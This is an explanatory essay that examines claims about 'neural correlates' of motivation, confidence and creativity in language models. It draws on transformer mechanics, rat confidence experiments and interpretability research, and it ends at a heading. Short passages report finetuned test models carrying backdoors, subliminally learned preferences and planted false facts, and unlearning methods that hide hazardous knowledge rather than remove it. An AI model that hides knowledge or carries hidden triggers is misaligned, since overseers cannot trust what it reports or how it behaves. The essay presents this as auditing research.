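# Testing claims about "neural correlates" of motivation and confidence in language models

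## The claims and the parts of a language model they refer to

A neural correlate is activity in a nervous system that varies with a mental state or a behaviour. For example, certain cells in a rat's brain fire more after a difficult choice than after an easy one. Some texts now apply this vocabulary to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots sometimes use it too when answering questions about themselves. A made-up composite of such statements is that a model "allocates 40% of its processing to motivation, reinforces confidence pathways and activates its innovation centre".

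The composite claim resembles a laboratory finding but doesn't specify what anyone measured. Its percentage implies a total and a way to divide it. "Pathway" implies a route by which one part of the network affects another, "reinforces" implies that the route has become stronger, and "centre" implies a place. One of these can be true without the others. A network might carry information about confidence without keeping it in one place, or have a place for something without anyone being able to assign it a percentage. Motivation and confidence also need separate evidence, since good evidence for a confidence pathway would not support a percentage for motivation.

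### Confidence, motivation and innovation

Confidence has the most exact definition. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system's estimate of whether its own answer is correct, which makes it a probability. A signal that only tracked how hard a question is for everyone would not fit this definition, because it would be low on every hard question whether or not the model's answer was right. Confidence is also different from a confident tone, since a model can word a wild guess firmly.

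Motivation is what starts, directs and sustains goal-directed behaviour. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same wording, taken from psychology. *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy*, a review of motivation and its loss, separates a directional side, towards or away from something, from an "activational" side of vigour and persistence. For example, an animal may know which food it prefers and still fail to climb a barrier to get it. In a language model, the corresponding behaviours would be attempting a task, choosing it over another, and keeping at it.

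That definition is still loose. *Neuroscientific Model of Motivational Process* says that motivation can't be clearly distinguished from drive, need, intention, desire, goal, value or volition. If some internal quantity in a language model rises when a prompt offers a reward, one researcher may call it motivation and another may call it the value of the reward. The data will fit both descriptions until someone specifies which behaviour the quantity should affect.

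The composite uses "innovation" to mean the production of output that is both new and useful, which is the usual definition of creativity. Simonton, in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, finds some version of these two criteria to be by far the most common in the research literature. Both are needed, because a random string of letters is new and a copied recipe is useful. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, note that turning the two criteria into a score has proved difficult. Economists also require that the idea be put into use or made available for others to use, as in the OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018*, the international guide to measuring innovation. By that definition, nothing inside a model could be an innovation centre by itself, because part of the innovating happens outside the model. Even by the looser definition, newness and usefulness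 are properties of an output, which people judge by comparing it with other outputs and with a purpose. Confidence and motivation are at least candidates for internal states, but an "innovation state" requires a further assumption.

### One question through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and altering the working parts of these models, describes the standard design. The design is easiest to follow with a single input, such as the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with an instruction to answer in one word.

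A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, in a table that covers the model's whole vocabulary. The text is now a row of vectors, one at each token position.

These vectors go through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. A layer adds to the stream and does not replace it, and it does so twice, first with an attention block and then with a multilayer perceptron, or MLP (Zhang and colleagues call it a feed-forward network). If x is the stream on entering a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

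x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ is what the next layer receives. Since everything is addition, researchers can later take the sum apart and work out how much each block contributed to the answer.

Attention moves information between positions. The vector at the final position begins as the table entry for the last token of the prompt and contains no information about Australia. Each of a layer's many attention heads, working in parallel, computes a score for that position and every earlier one. The head converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one, transforms the vectors at those positions, and adds them to the final position in proportion to their shares. If "Australia" gets a share of 0.7, most of what this head adds comes from there. So a transformer does contain percentages, but they are divided among positions in a text, not among psychological functions.

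The MLP handles one position at a time. Each of its neurons has two lists of weights. The neuron multiplies the incoming vector by the first list, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies the second list by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. For example, a neuron could respond to "capital" and "Australia" together and push the stream towards "Canberra". Few real neurons are this specific. Zhang and colleagues explain that networks represent more features than they have neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This makes it harder to find a centre by looking for its neurons.

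After the last layer, a final table of weights turns the vector at the last position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the total. Suppose, with invented numbers and with each city's name as a single token, that "Canberra" gets a logit of 5, "Sydney" gets 3 and everything else scores too low to matter. Then

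P(Canberra) = e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³) ≈ 0.88

and "Sydney" has the remaining 0.12. The program now either takes the top token or draws one at random according to these probabilities. Under random drawing about one run in eight prints "Sydney". The program appends the token to the text and repeats the whole process if the answer needs more.

The figure 0.88 is the probability of a token, and experiments have to establish whether it also works as an estimate of how likely the model is to be right. Researchers can compare it with how often the model is correct. They can also ask the model to state a confidence figure in words, which may differ from the token probability.

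The numbers described so far are either weights or activations. The tables and the matrices inside the attention and MLP blocks consist of weights, which are fixed by training and stay the same from one question to the next. The residual stream, attention shares, neurons' outputs and logits are activations, which the model computes anew for each input. Kumaran and colleagues point out that a deterministic model therefore produces identical logits for identical inputs. If the question about Australia yields "Canberra" on one run and "Sydney" on the next, the difference arose in the random draw, and the internal states before that draw did not differ in confidence. The composite claim mixes weights and activations. "Activates" can only refer to activations, but "reinforces" suggests a lasting change, which would ordinarily mean a change in the weights, and an ordinary conversation does not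 change them.

### Decision confidence in rats

Neuroscientists use "correlate" in a strict sense and a loose one. The strict sense comes from research on consciousness. *The No-Report Paradigm*, which discusses methods in that field, quotes Christof Koch's definition of a correlate as the "minimal neuronal mechanisms jointly sufficient for any specific conscious experience". It adds that the word leaves open whether those mechanisms cause the experience, instantiate it or are identical with it. In the loose sense, a correlate is any activity that varies with the state. Experiments on confidence mostly use the loose sense, and one set of them is close enough to the composite claim to serve as an example of what evidence for it would look like.

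In 2008 Adam Kepecs, Naoshige Uchida, Hatim Zariwala and Zachary Mainen published recordings of single neurons in rats as they classified smells. *Study shows that laboratory rats calculate confidence to make decisions* (Medical Xpress, 2008), the laboratory's own account, describes the procedure. A rat smelled a mixture of two chemicals, indicated which was stronger, and got a small reward if it was right. The choice was harder when the mixture was closer to even. The researchers found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, that fired much more vigorously after hard choices.

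This alone does not rule out a response to ambiguous smells. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, a review of work on confidence and error detection, single out a result that does. Firing differed between correct and wrong choices after the rat had chosen but before it learned the outcome, even when the choices were equally difficult. Rewards on earlier trials did not explain the difference either. Masset, Ott and colleagues later reported, in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, that the same neurons encode confidence for sounds as well as smells, which neurons that responded only to ambiguous smells would not do.

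The 2008 team also checked whether the rats' behaviour reflected the estimate. They lengthened the delay before the reward and let the rats give up and start a new trial. The rats gave up more often on uncertain trials. So both a neural signal and the rats' behaviour varied with the chance of being right.

Neither observation establishes that the signal produced the behaviour. *Towards causal mechanisms of consciousness through focused transcranial brain stimulation* argues that recordings show two events occurring together, but not whether one causes the other. *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle*, however, counts deliberately changing the task or the state and then observing the brain as a kind of intervention, and adds that researchers usually want to find "difference-makers" anyway. In the rats, changing the smell changed the firing, so the firing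 depends on the decision. Testing whether the waiting depends on the firing takes a different experiment.

Lak, Costa and colleagues supplied it in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence* (2014). They measured how long a rat would stay at the reward port before leaving, on wrong choices and on a few correct ones for which they withheld the water. They also worked out how long an ideal animal should stay:

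waiting time = τ ln [ C/(1 − C) × (1 − kτ)/(kτ) ]

Here C is the animal's confidence, τ describes how the reward delays are spread out (1.5 seconds in the experiment), and k is the rate of reward the animal could earn by leaving and starting again. Assuming k is 0.1 rewards per second, an animal that is 90% sure should wait about 5.9 seconds, and one that is 60% sure should wait about 3.2 seconds. The formula predicts a measurable waiting time from the animal's hidden confidence, and the rats' waiting times followed the predicted pattern.

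The researchers then silenced the orbitofrontal cortex of four rats with a drug. The rats classified smells as accurately as before and waited as long on average, but the connection between waiting and being right weakened, with shorter waits after correct choices and longer waits after wrong ones. This helps distinguish confidence from motivation, which are also easy to confuse in language models, because a rat that had only lost interest in water would have left early every time.

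Even this result does not establish that the brain has a confidence centre. The location matters, because the drug had no effect on either measure when it was injected beside the target region. But Lak and colleagues leave open whether the orbitofrontal cortex computes confidence or receives it from elsewhere, and they think other regions probably compute it together with the choice and pass it on. In monkeys, neurons in the parietal cortex that track the decision also carry information about confidence. Researchers also disagree about how confidence is computed. Yeung and Summerfield doubt that it is simply a readout of the evidence at the moment of choice, because people sometimes change their minds just after choosing, so some processing must happen after the choice.

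### "Neural" in a brain and in an artificial network

A neuron in a rat is a living cell that fires in pulses over time, and its response to the same smell varies from trial to trial. In an MLP, "neuron" refers to a weighted sum followed by a simple function, which a computer evaluates once for each token. Despite the shared name and loose historical connection, a finding about one kind of network is not evidence about the other until someone tests whether it holds there. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports one kind of internal structure across many sorts of artificial network, but rightly declines to make strong claims about the brain without studies of brain recordings.

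"Neural correlates" can also refer to activity in human brains. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, studies correlations between a model's activations and the brain responses that scanners record while people do language tasks. Such results are evidence about whether models and brains represent language in similar ways, but they don't support the claim that a model has a confidence pathway.

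Borrowed anatomical terms are harmless when they come with a procedure for identifying and testing what they refer to. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe an "atlas" of 270 "parcels" in a small language model. Each parcel is a cluster of features (units of activity that researchers have isolated and labelled) that respond alike across many tasks. The team tested whether each parcel's label predicted its activity on new examples, and whether altering a parcel changed the output as the label implied. They compare the results with human data "without implying biological equivalence". Kumaran and colleagues similarly apply the theory behind the rat experiments to a specific quantity, the difference between a model's logits for two possible answers. They state that their conclusion concerns the function of this difference,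 not how the network implements it.

So the brain vocabulary does not by itself make the composite claim false, but we need to know which observations would make each part of it true or false. In the rat experiments, it would have counted against a confidence signal if neurons had fired the same way after right and wrong choices of equal difficulty, and against a causal role for the region if the rats' waiting had still tracked correctness after the drug. A claim about a model's motivation or innovation also needs possible results that would count against it.

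None of these observations would settle whether a model feels sure or feels driven. Nahum and colleagues adopt what they call a functional perspective, which defines motivation by what a system does, regardless of what, if anything, it experiences. The definitions of confidence and innovation above work the same way. The researchers in the rat studies could likewise show that a rat's brain estimates its chance of being right, and that the rat acts on the estimate, without first deciding what, if anything, being unsure feels like to a rat.

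## What a percentage, a reinforced pathway or an activation centre would mean

In the composite claim, motivation accounts for 40% of a model's processing. Researchers can compute several totals for a transformer, so the figure could mean quite different things.

### Percentages

| Quantity | What the total is | What has a share in it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | All multiplications and additions for one token | Layers, attention heads, MLPs |
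| Attention weights | 1, for each head at each position | Positions in the text |
| Routing | All tokens that reach a layer | Alternative MLPs within the layer |
| Squared norm | The summed squared lengths of the vectors that components add to the residual stream | Components |
| Variance explained | The variation in some measured quantity across many inputs | Whatever predicts the quantity |
| Share of an output effect | One logit, or the difference between two | Components, or connections between them |

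The right-hand column lists no psychological functions. To get a figure for motivation, someone would have to label every component or position as motivational or not. Labels for different functions would also have to be mutually exclusive. Otherwise, a neuron that helped a model persist at a task and estimate its chance of success would count towards both motivation and confidence, and the shares could add up to more than 100%.

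"Processing" most naturally refers to arithmetic, and the claim is weakest on that reading. Multiplying a vector by a table of weights takes the same number of multiplications whatever numbers the vector contains. Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, has 36 layers with 12,288 MLP neurons each, or 442,368 in all, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues experiments on this model. It is a dense model, which means that it uses all of its layers' weights for every token, so it evaluates all 442,368 neurons at each position whether the text is a pep talk or a tax form. Attention takes more arithmetic as a text gets longer, but the topic makes hardly any difference. A model may write more about motivation when a user asks it to, but that would be a percentage of the text, which anyone could count without looking inside the model.

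*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) treats the redistribution of mental resources as part of an emotion. Fear, for example, narrows a person's attention and speeds up decisions about threats. The paper argues that language models have no faster pathways, no narrowing of attention and no sustained shift in how they weigh incoming information. The arithmetic supports the claim about speed, but the architecture doesn't rule out a narrowing of attention. Attention heads compute their shares anew for each input, so a prompt about a threat could concentrate those shares on fewer words. Researchers could measure whether it does, but the resulting percentage would measure attention to certain words rather than fear.

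Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models rather than dense ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that these models send each input to only some of a layer's MLPs, which engineers call experts. The percentage of tokens that an expert processes can therefore depend on the text. One expert might process 12% of the tokens in a pep talk and 3% of those in a tax form. But "expert" is only a name for a block of weights, and the difference might be due to the pep talk's exclamation marks rather than its motivational content.

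The last three quantities in the table can give different figures for the same component on the same prompt. Suppose that the residual stream has only two numbers and that two components add to it. Component A adds (3, 0) on every prompt. Component B adds (0, 4) on the prompt in question and other amounts on other prompts. The squared length of a vector is the sum of its squared entries, so A has

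3² / (3² + 4²) = 9/25 = 36%

of the summed squared norm. Suppose also that the model computes the score for its answer by multiplying the first number by 1 and the second by 0.25. A then contributes 3 and B contributes 1, so A supplies

3 / (3 + 1) = 75%

of the score. Now take many prompts and ask why the score is higher on some than on others. A's contribution never changes, so all the variation comes from B, and A explains 0% of the variance.

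All three figures are correct. If A were the "motivation" component, its share would be 36%, 75% or 0%, depending on a choice that isn't specified in the composite claim. We can't interpret a percentage without knowing that choice.

Researchers often measure a component's share by ablation, which means removing its contribution and seeing how the output changes. The result depends on what replaces that contribution. Setting A to zero lowers the score from 4 to 1, but replacing A with its average over many prompts leaves the score at 4, because A already adds its average amount. Arora and colleagues mainly use averages, and note that zeros can produce activations unlike those the model normally has. Shares can also be negative or exceed 100%. If the model multiplied the second number by −0.25, the score would be 2, of which A would supply 150% and B −50%.

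Percentages can still be informative when researchers specify all this. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a model's behaviour on one task. Their task was grammatical agreement. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is", and the score is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. They measured how much of this score survives when only the circuit works normally and every other unit of the same kind stays at its average:

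faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with every unit averaged) / (score of the full model − score with every unit averaged)

In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 of the roughly 460,000 MLP neurons brought this figure close to 100%. So fewer than one neuron in 2,000 produced nearly all of the measured effect. Both percentages are sound, but quoting only one would give a misleading picture of how much of the model deals with grammar.

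A similar gap appears across ordinary text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run of a newer Qwen model. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%, so most activations, by count, do very little. But a 2.9% rise in loss doesn't mean the model lost 2.9% of its ability. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, points out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last small improvements take far more training. A reply adds that researchers can make a method look good by comparing it with removing all of a layer's activity, which does so much damage that almost any method seems to recover most of the lost performance.

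The research on confidence also contains a well-defined percentage, called the mediated share. In this case, 67.1% of one intervention's effect passes through one specified variable. This figure is not a percentage of the model's processing either.

Figures like the composite's 40% may not come from any measurement. A search of the preprint repository arXiv on 6 December 2026, covering papers since 2025, found no study that measured the share of processing given to motivation, confidence or creativity, though one search can't rule out that such a study exists. The top result was the behavioural study by Nahum and colleagues, which relies on what models report about their motivation and how they then behave. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) comes closer because it measures internal "units" that it names after moods, energy and motivation. The motivation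 unit is paired with a question about how actively the model would work on tasks that someone gives it repeatedly. But a unit's activation is an amount, and converting it to a share would require adding up everything else in the model on the same scale.

### Reinforced pathways

A conversation can make a model's later answers sound more confident. If a user writes "you're an expert, so don't hedge", those words remain in the text the model processes at every later step. They change the model's activations but not its weights, so the effect ends once the words are no longer in that text. When a chatbot "remembers" a user's preferences from last week, a program has usually saved some text and inserted it into the new prompt.

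Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* notes that each training step updates millions or billions of parameters, mostly weights. Testing whether training reinforced a pathway therefore means comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved before and after that training.

The comparison needs the same inputs for both checkpoints and a measure of what the pathway contributes. Suppose a neuron's activation on some question is 2, and each unit of activation raises the logit for "I'm certain" by 0.5. Its contribution is 1. If its activation on the same question is 3 after training, the contribution is 1.5, and it is reasonable to say that training strengthened this pathway. But the logit could also rise by 0.5 if this neuron stayed the same and training weakened another neuron that had been lowering the logit. A model may therefore sound more certain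 after training without having a stronger confidence pathway. For connections between neurons, Arora and colleagues compute how much of the final logits flows through the path from one neuron to another. Measuring this flow before and after training would be a fairly literal test of whether training "reinforces" a pathway.

Most researchers who compare checkpoints have so far only tested whether training left a trace they can recognise. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studies finetuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller body of text. The researchers ran random text through a model before and after finetuning and calculated the difference in activations on the first few tokens. When they added this difference back into the activations while the model was writing, a technique known as steering, the model produced text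 similar to the finetuning data. The method worked on models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Because the difference appears even on random text, it is better evidence of a general bias towards a subject than of a stronger pathway that the model uses when the subject comes up.

*Diff Mining* (2026) finds similar traces in the outputs by comparing logits. One test model had learned false facts about baking cakes, such as that the butter should be frozen and the oven set to 450 degrees, and the comparison clearly picked out baking words. Another had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from another model's outputs that never mention it. Although its training data consisted only of number sequences, the words that stood out included "cats", "kitten" and "furry".

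These results identify the topic of the training, but a pathway also has a location. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) looks for one, and can do so because of how its models were finetuned. LoRA, a cheap method of finetuning, leaves the original table of weights W alone and trains two narrow tables, B and A, whose product the model adds to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. B and A might be only eight numbers wide and together contain 65,536 numbers. Because the addition is separate from W, the researchers could switch it on for some components and token positions and leave it off elsewhere to find out which ones produce the subliminal effect. This is much closer to testing a pathway than comparing outputs is. The paper's title also gives a reason for caution, since a route that exists only because of the finetuning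 method may be absent from a model that learned the same behaviour another way.

Training can strengthen something already in the model or build something new, and "reinforces" fits only the first. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* examines backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. This behaviour emerges when developers finetune models to reason at length. The researchers found a direction in the original model's residual stream (a line in the space of activations, along which some property may vary). Steering the finetuned model along this direction systematically produced backtracking. They conclude that finetuning repurposed the direction, which partly drives the new behaviour.

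Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion about neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a case study from the Anthropic Fellows Program. They found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. To find the neurons behind each trained behaviour, they compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the base model. Researchers had deliberately given each finetuned model a known fault. Some had a backdoor, which changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. Others misbehaved broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples, or had acquired a preference through subliminal learning. The comparison also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

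So it is reasonable to think that training can reinforce existing parts of a network. But reuse is broader than reinforcement, because a neuron can keep its function and start responding in new situations without contributing more in the old ones. In the same piece, Shone and Dunlap also give a reason not to infer the state of a pathway from behaviour alone. Most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

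A comparison of checkpoints would also need a control to support a claim about confidence. Each training step alters so many weights that any training will slightly change almost every pathway. Researchers would have to show that training meant to affect confidence strengthened the pathway more than an equal amount of training on unrelated text, such as recipes.

### Neurons, directions and distributed sets

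A centre in a brain is a physical location, so researchers can inject a drug into it or miss it by a few millimetres. Units within a transformer layer have no such distances between them. The numbering of an MLP's neurons is arbitrary, so if an engineer swapped neuron 5 with neuron 9,000, along with all their weights, the model would give the same answers. Layers do have an order, so a process can happen early or late. Apart from that, an "activation centre" could only be a set of units grouped by what they do.

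The simplest candidate is a single neuron. "Entropy neurons", for example, affect how spread out a model's output probabilities are, so they are relevant to confidence. A direction is more general. Suppose that two neurons have activations a and b, and that a model is more likely to be right when a + b is large. Either neuron alone would be a poor guide, because a could be high while b was low, but the direction (1, 1) would track the sum exactly. The "welfare axis" in research on reinforcement learning is also a proposed direction. A function can also depend on many neurons in different layers, each making a small difference, so that no single direction in one layer contains all of it.

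Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues devised a way to find out which of these applies. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the input from a model's activations, and limited each probe to k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 does nearly as well as one with hundreds, a single neuron carries most of the information. If accuracy keeps climbing as k grows, the information is spread across many neurons. With k = 1, they found individual neurons that were highly relevant to particular features. A successful probe shows where information is available, but the model may not use it.

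### Superposition and learned features

For several years, most researchers in this field expected to learn little from single neurons because too many appeared to respond to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The best-known example, a neuron in an image classifier, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the overlap that results when a network represents more features than it has neurons. According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's researchers studied superposition in 2022 using toy models small enough to understand fully.

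Two neurons are enough to show how it could work. Three features can have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. If only the first feature is present, the neurons' activations are (1, 0). Multiplying the activations by a feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results gives a reading for that feature, which is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others. If the network then sets negative readings to zero, it recovers the correct values for all three features from two neurons. If the first two features occur together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and those two features each read as 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well when features seldom occur together. Thousands of neurons have room for a great many directions that barely interfere with one another.

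If networks do this, the individual neuron is the wrong thing to study. In the example, the first neuron's activation depends on all three features. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that they train to rewrite a model's activations in terms of a longer list of features. For a vector of activations x, the feature activations are

f = g(W(x − b) + c)

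where W, b and c come from training and g usually turns negative numbers into zero. A second table of weights then reconstructs x from f. The training rewards accurate reconstruction with as few active features as possible. The autoencoders that Arora and colleagues used for comparison are eight times as wide as the vectors they rewrite, so for Llama 3.1 8B they turn 4,096 numbers into 32,768 possible features, most of which are zero on any given token.

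The reconstruction is imperfect. In 2024 Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best available autoencoders into a model's residual stream usually made the predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Arora and colleagues add that learned features can also have several meanings, which is the problem autoencoders were supposed to solve. A "confidence feature" in such a dictionary might therefore be partly an artefact of the dictionary.

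### The case for neurons in 2026

During 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Arora and colleagues attribute part of the earlier disappointing results to measuring in the wrong place. Earlier comparisons used the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream, which already mixes the contributions of all its neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits for grammatical agreement became about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating each neuron's effect, these circuits were as small as those made of learned features.

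The team then asked a version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to the capital of Texas. The team found 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer and picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The team then multiplied the activations in each group by a chosen factor. Suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capitals of other states, as the label implied. Scaling five of the groups changed the model's first choice of answer, but scaling the "state" group did not, so a sensible label did not guarantee the expected effect. On a set of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The main drawback, which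 the team acknowledge, is that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

In November, Goodfire, a company that develops methods for understanding neural networks, published its own case for studying individual neurons. Tigges and colleagues wrote that neurons would be hopeless as units of study if they rarely had an identifiable role, if they responded strongly to inputs too mixed for a short description to cover, or if the descriptions were too vague to predict anything. Their tests included the ablation of weak activations, and they also traced what drives each neuron and how later parts of the network use its output. They found that most neurons have one function or one that clearly dominates. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado and occasionally about tornadoes.

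To test the descriptions, the researchers gave them to another model and asked it to predict whether a neuron would fire somewhere in a passage. It was right 95% of the time. The comparison passages were random text, though, and telling a passage about Colorado from a random one is easier than telling it from one about Utah. In a harder test, the judge model had to estimate a neuron's activation token by token. Replacing the neuron's activations with these estimates undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. This result applies to strong activations, where the researchers found that neurons have most of their influence. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

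Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, address three objections to using neurons to interpret models: that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that the way a model represents a concept changes from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They look at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel in the New Testament. In both cases it adds "John" to the output, which connects the seemingly unrelated inputs. The automatic description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

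Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens to read a neuron's output. The method, which Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, is to nudge the residual stream at one layer, record how the final layer changes, and average this over many texts. The result is a matrix J that describes the layer's typical influence on the output. If w is the vector that a neuron adds and U is the final weight matrix, then U J w estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's logit. Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output means roughly the same thing across most layers. The first finding does not show that each neuron has a single meaning, because a neuron could contribute different concepts in different texts.

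Shone and Dunlap largely agree with the critics on the third objection. Researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. They add that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so the fact is distributed but still readable. In the practical tests in their companion piece, neurons they chose by function detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did.

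*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata, makes the boldest version of the argument. He helped find the evidence that first made superposition popular, and now thinks that he and others misread it. He proposes that neurons start with one job and add related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination arbitrary. Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, and estimates that in one Qwen model about 90% of these sides have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI put the proportion of interpretable neurons at about 1.7%. Both the tools and the models have improved since, but he also says that the newer figure depends on how weak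 an activation one counts and what one regards as a single thing.

Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis, and Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, calls its most optimistic version highly speculative. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports contrary evidence from AlexNet, an early image model. It finds that explanations based on neurons are both less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. That result may not carry over to recent language models, and Cammarata attributes the messy neurons in another old image model to its architecture. On balance, the 2026 work is a good reason to include neurons in any search for a confidence or motivation signal, but not to search only there, since the signal a + b in the earlier example would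 still need two neurons.

### From an interpretable neuron to a psychological centre

Even if every neuron had one clear function, a model might have no centre for motivation or innovation. The neurons in these studies are tied to specific things such as Texas, Colorado and the name John. Motivation would have to affect how a model takes up and pursues tasks, whatever their subject. A neuron that fires on the word "motivated" would detect a topic, and could do so even in a model that gave up on every problem.

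A large effect from steering is not enough to identify an activation centre either. *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each neuron of Qwen3-8B up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, it answered that it was a smallpox virus, which doesn't show that it has a smallpox centre. The added vector was up to 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, and the study used only one question, with another model sorting the replies. A push of that size can produce a striking answer without revealing what the neuron does when the model runs normally. An "innovation neuron" found by the same method would be no more convincing.

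The drug experiment on rats suggests a better standard, because it impaired their use of confidence but not their ability to classify smells. Similarly, ablating an innovation centre should make a model's stories, designs and proofs less original, whether or not they also become less useful, while leaving its grammar and factual knowledge intact. Ablating equally active units elsewhere should not have the same effect. If only the stories became less original, that would link the units to stories rather than to innovation in general.

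## What models say about their own internal states

A chatbot that says 40% of its processing goes to motivation may be wrong, even though the processing is its own. People are often wrong about their own minds too. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that research on human self-knowledge is full of negative results, and that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour. A language model can also go wrong because it learned from a huge amount of text in which people describe their inner lives, and it can imitate those descriptions whatever its activations are.

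### When a self-report counts as evidence

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic proposed criteria for introspection in a 2025 study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. They include that a model's description of its internal state must be accurate and must causally depend on that state. A chatbot that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it learned that answer in training rather than by examining its own architecture. For the composite claim to meet the causal criterion, if motivation's share of processing fell from 40% to 20%, the share the model reports should also fall.

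The influence must also stay inside the model. A chatbot that has just written three cheerful paragraphs could infer from them that it is motivated, but so could any other reader. Singh and colleagues apply the same rule to the prompt, arguing that an answer is not evidence of access to anything internal if an outsider could work it out from the input alone. Researchers can test for such access by comparing a model with an outsider, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports mixed results. In one experiment, a model finetuned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements about their own linguistic knowledge, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, predicted their own probabilities no better than they predicted other models' probabilities.

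Lindsey's remaining criterion is that the model must represent the state as its own. If researchers stimulate neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin with "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because of the push, without representing love as something it is thinking about. This criterion is hard to test. Singh and colleagues note that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large, and would often be right. But the composite claim could omit this criterion. A thermometer doesn't represent its own state, but its reading is good evidence because it is accurate and depends on the temperature.

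Causal dependence is therefore the most useful thing to test. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) tests whether a self-report and the behaviour it describes have a common cause inside the network. In the finetuned models it examines, accurate self-reports appeared much later in training than the behaviour, so a model can have a trait for some time before it can describe it.

### Injecting a concept

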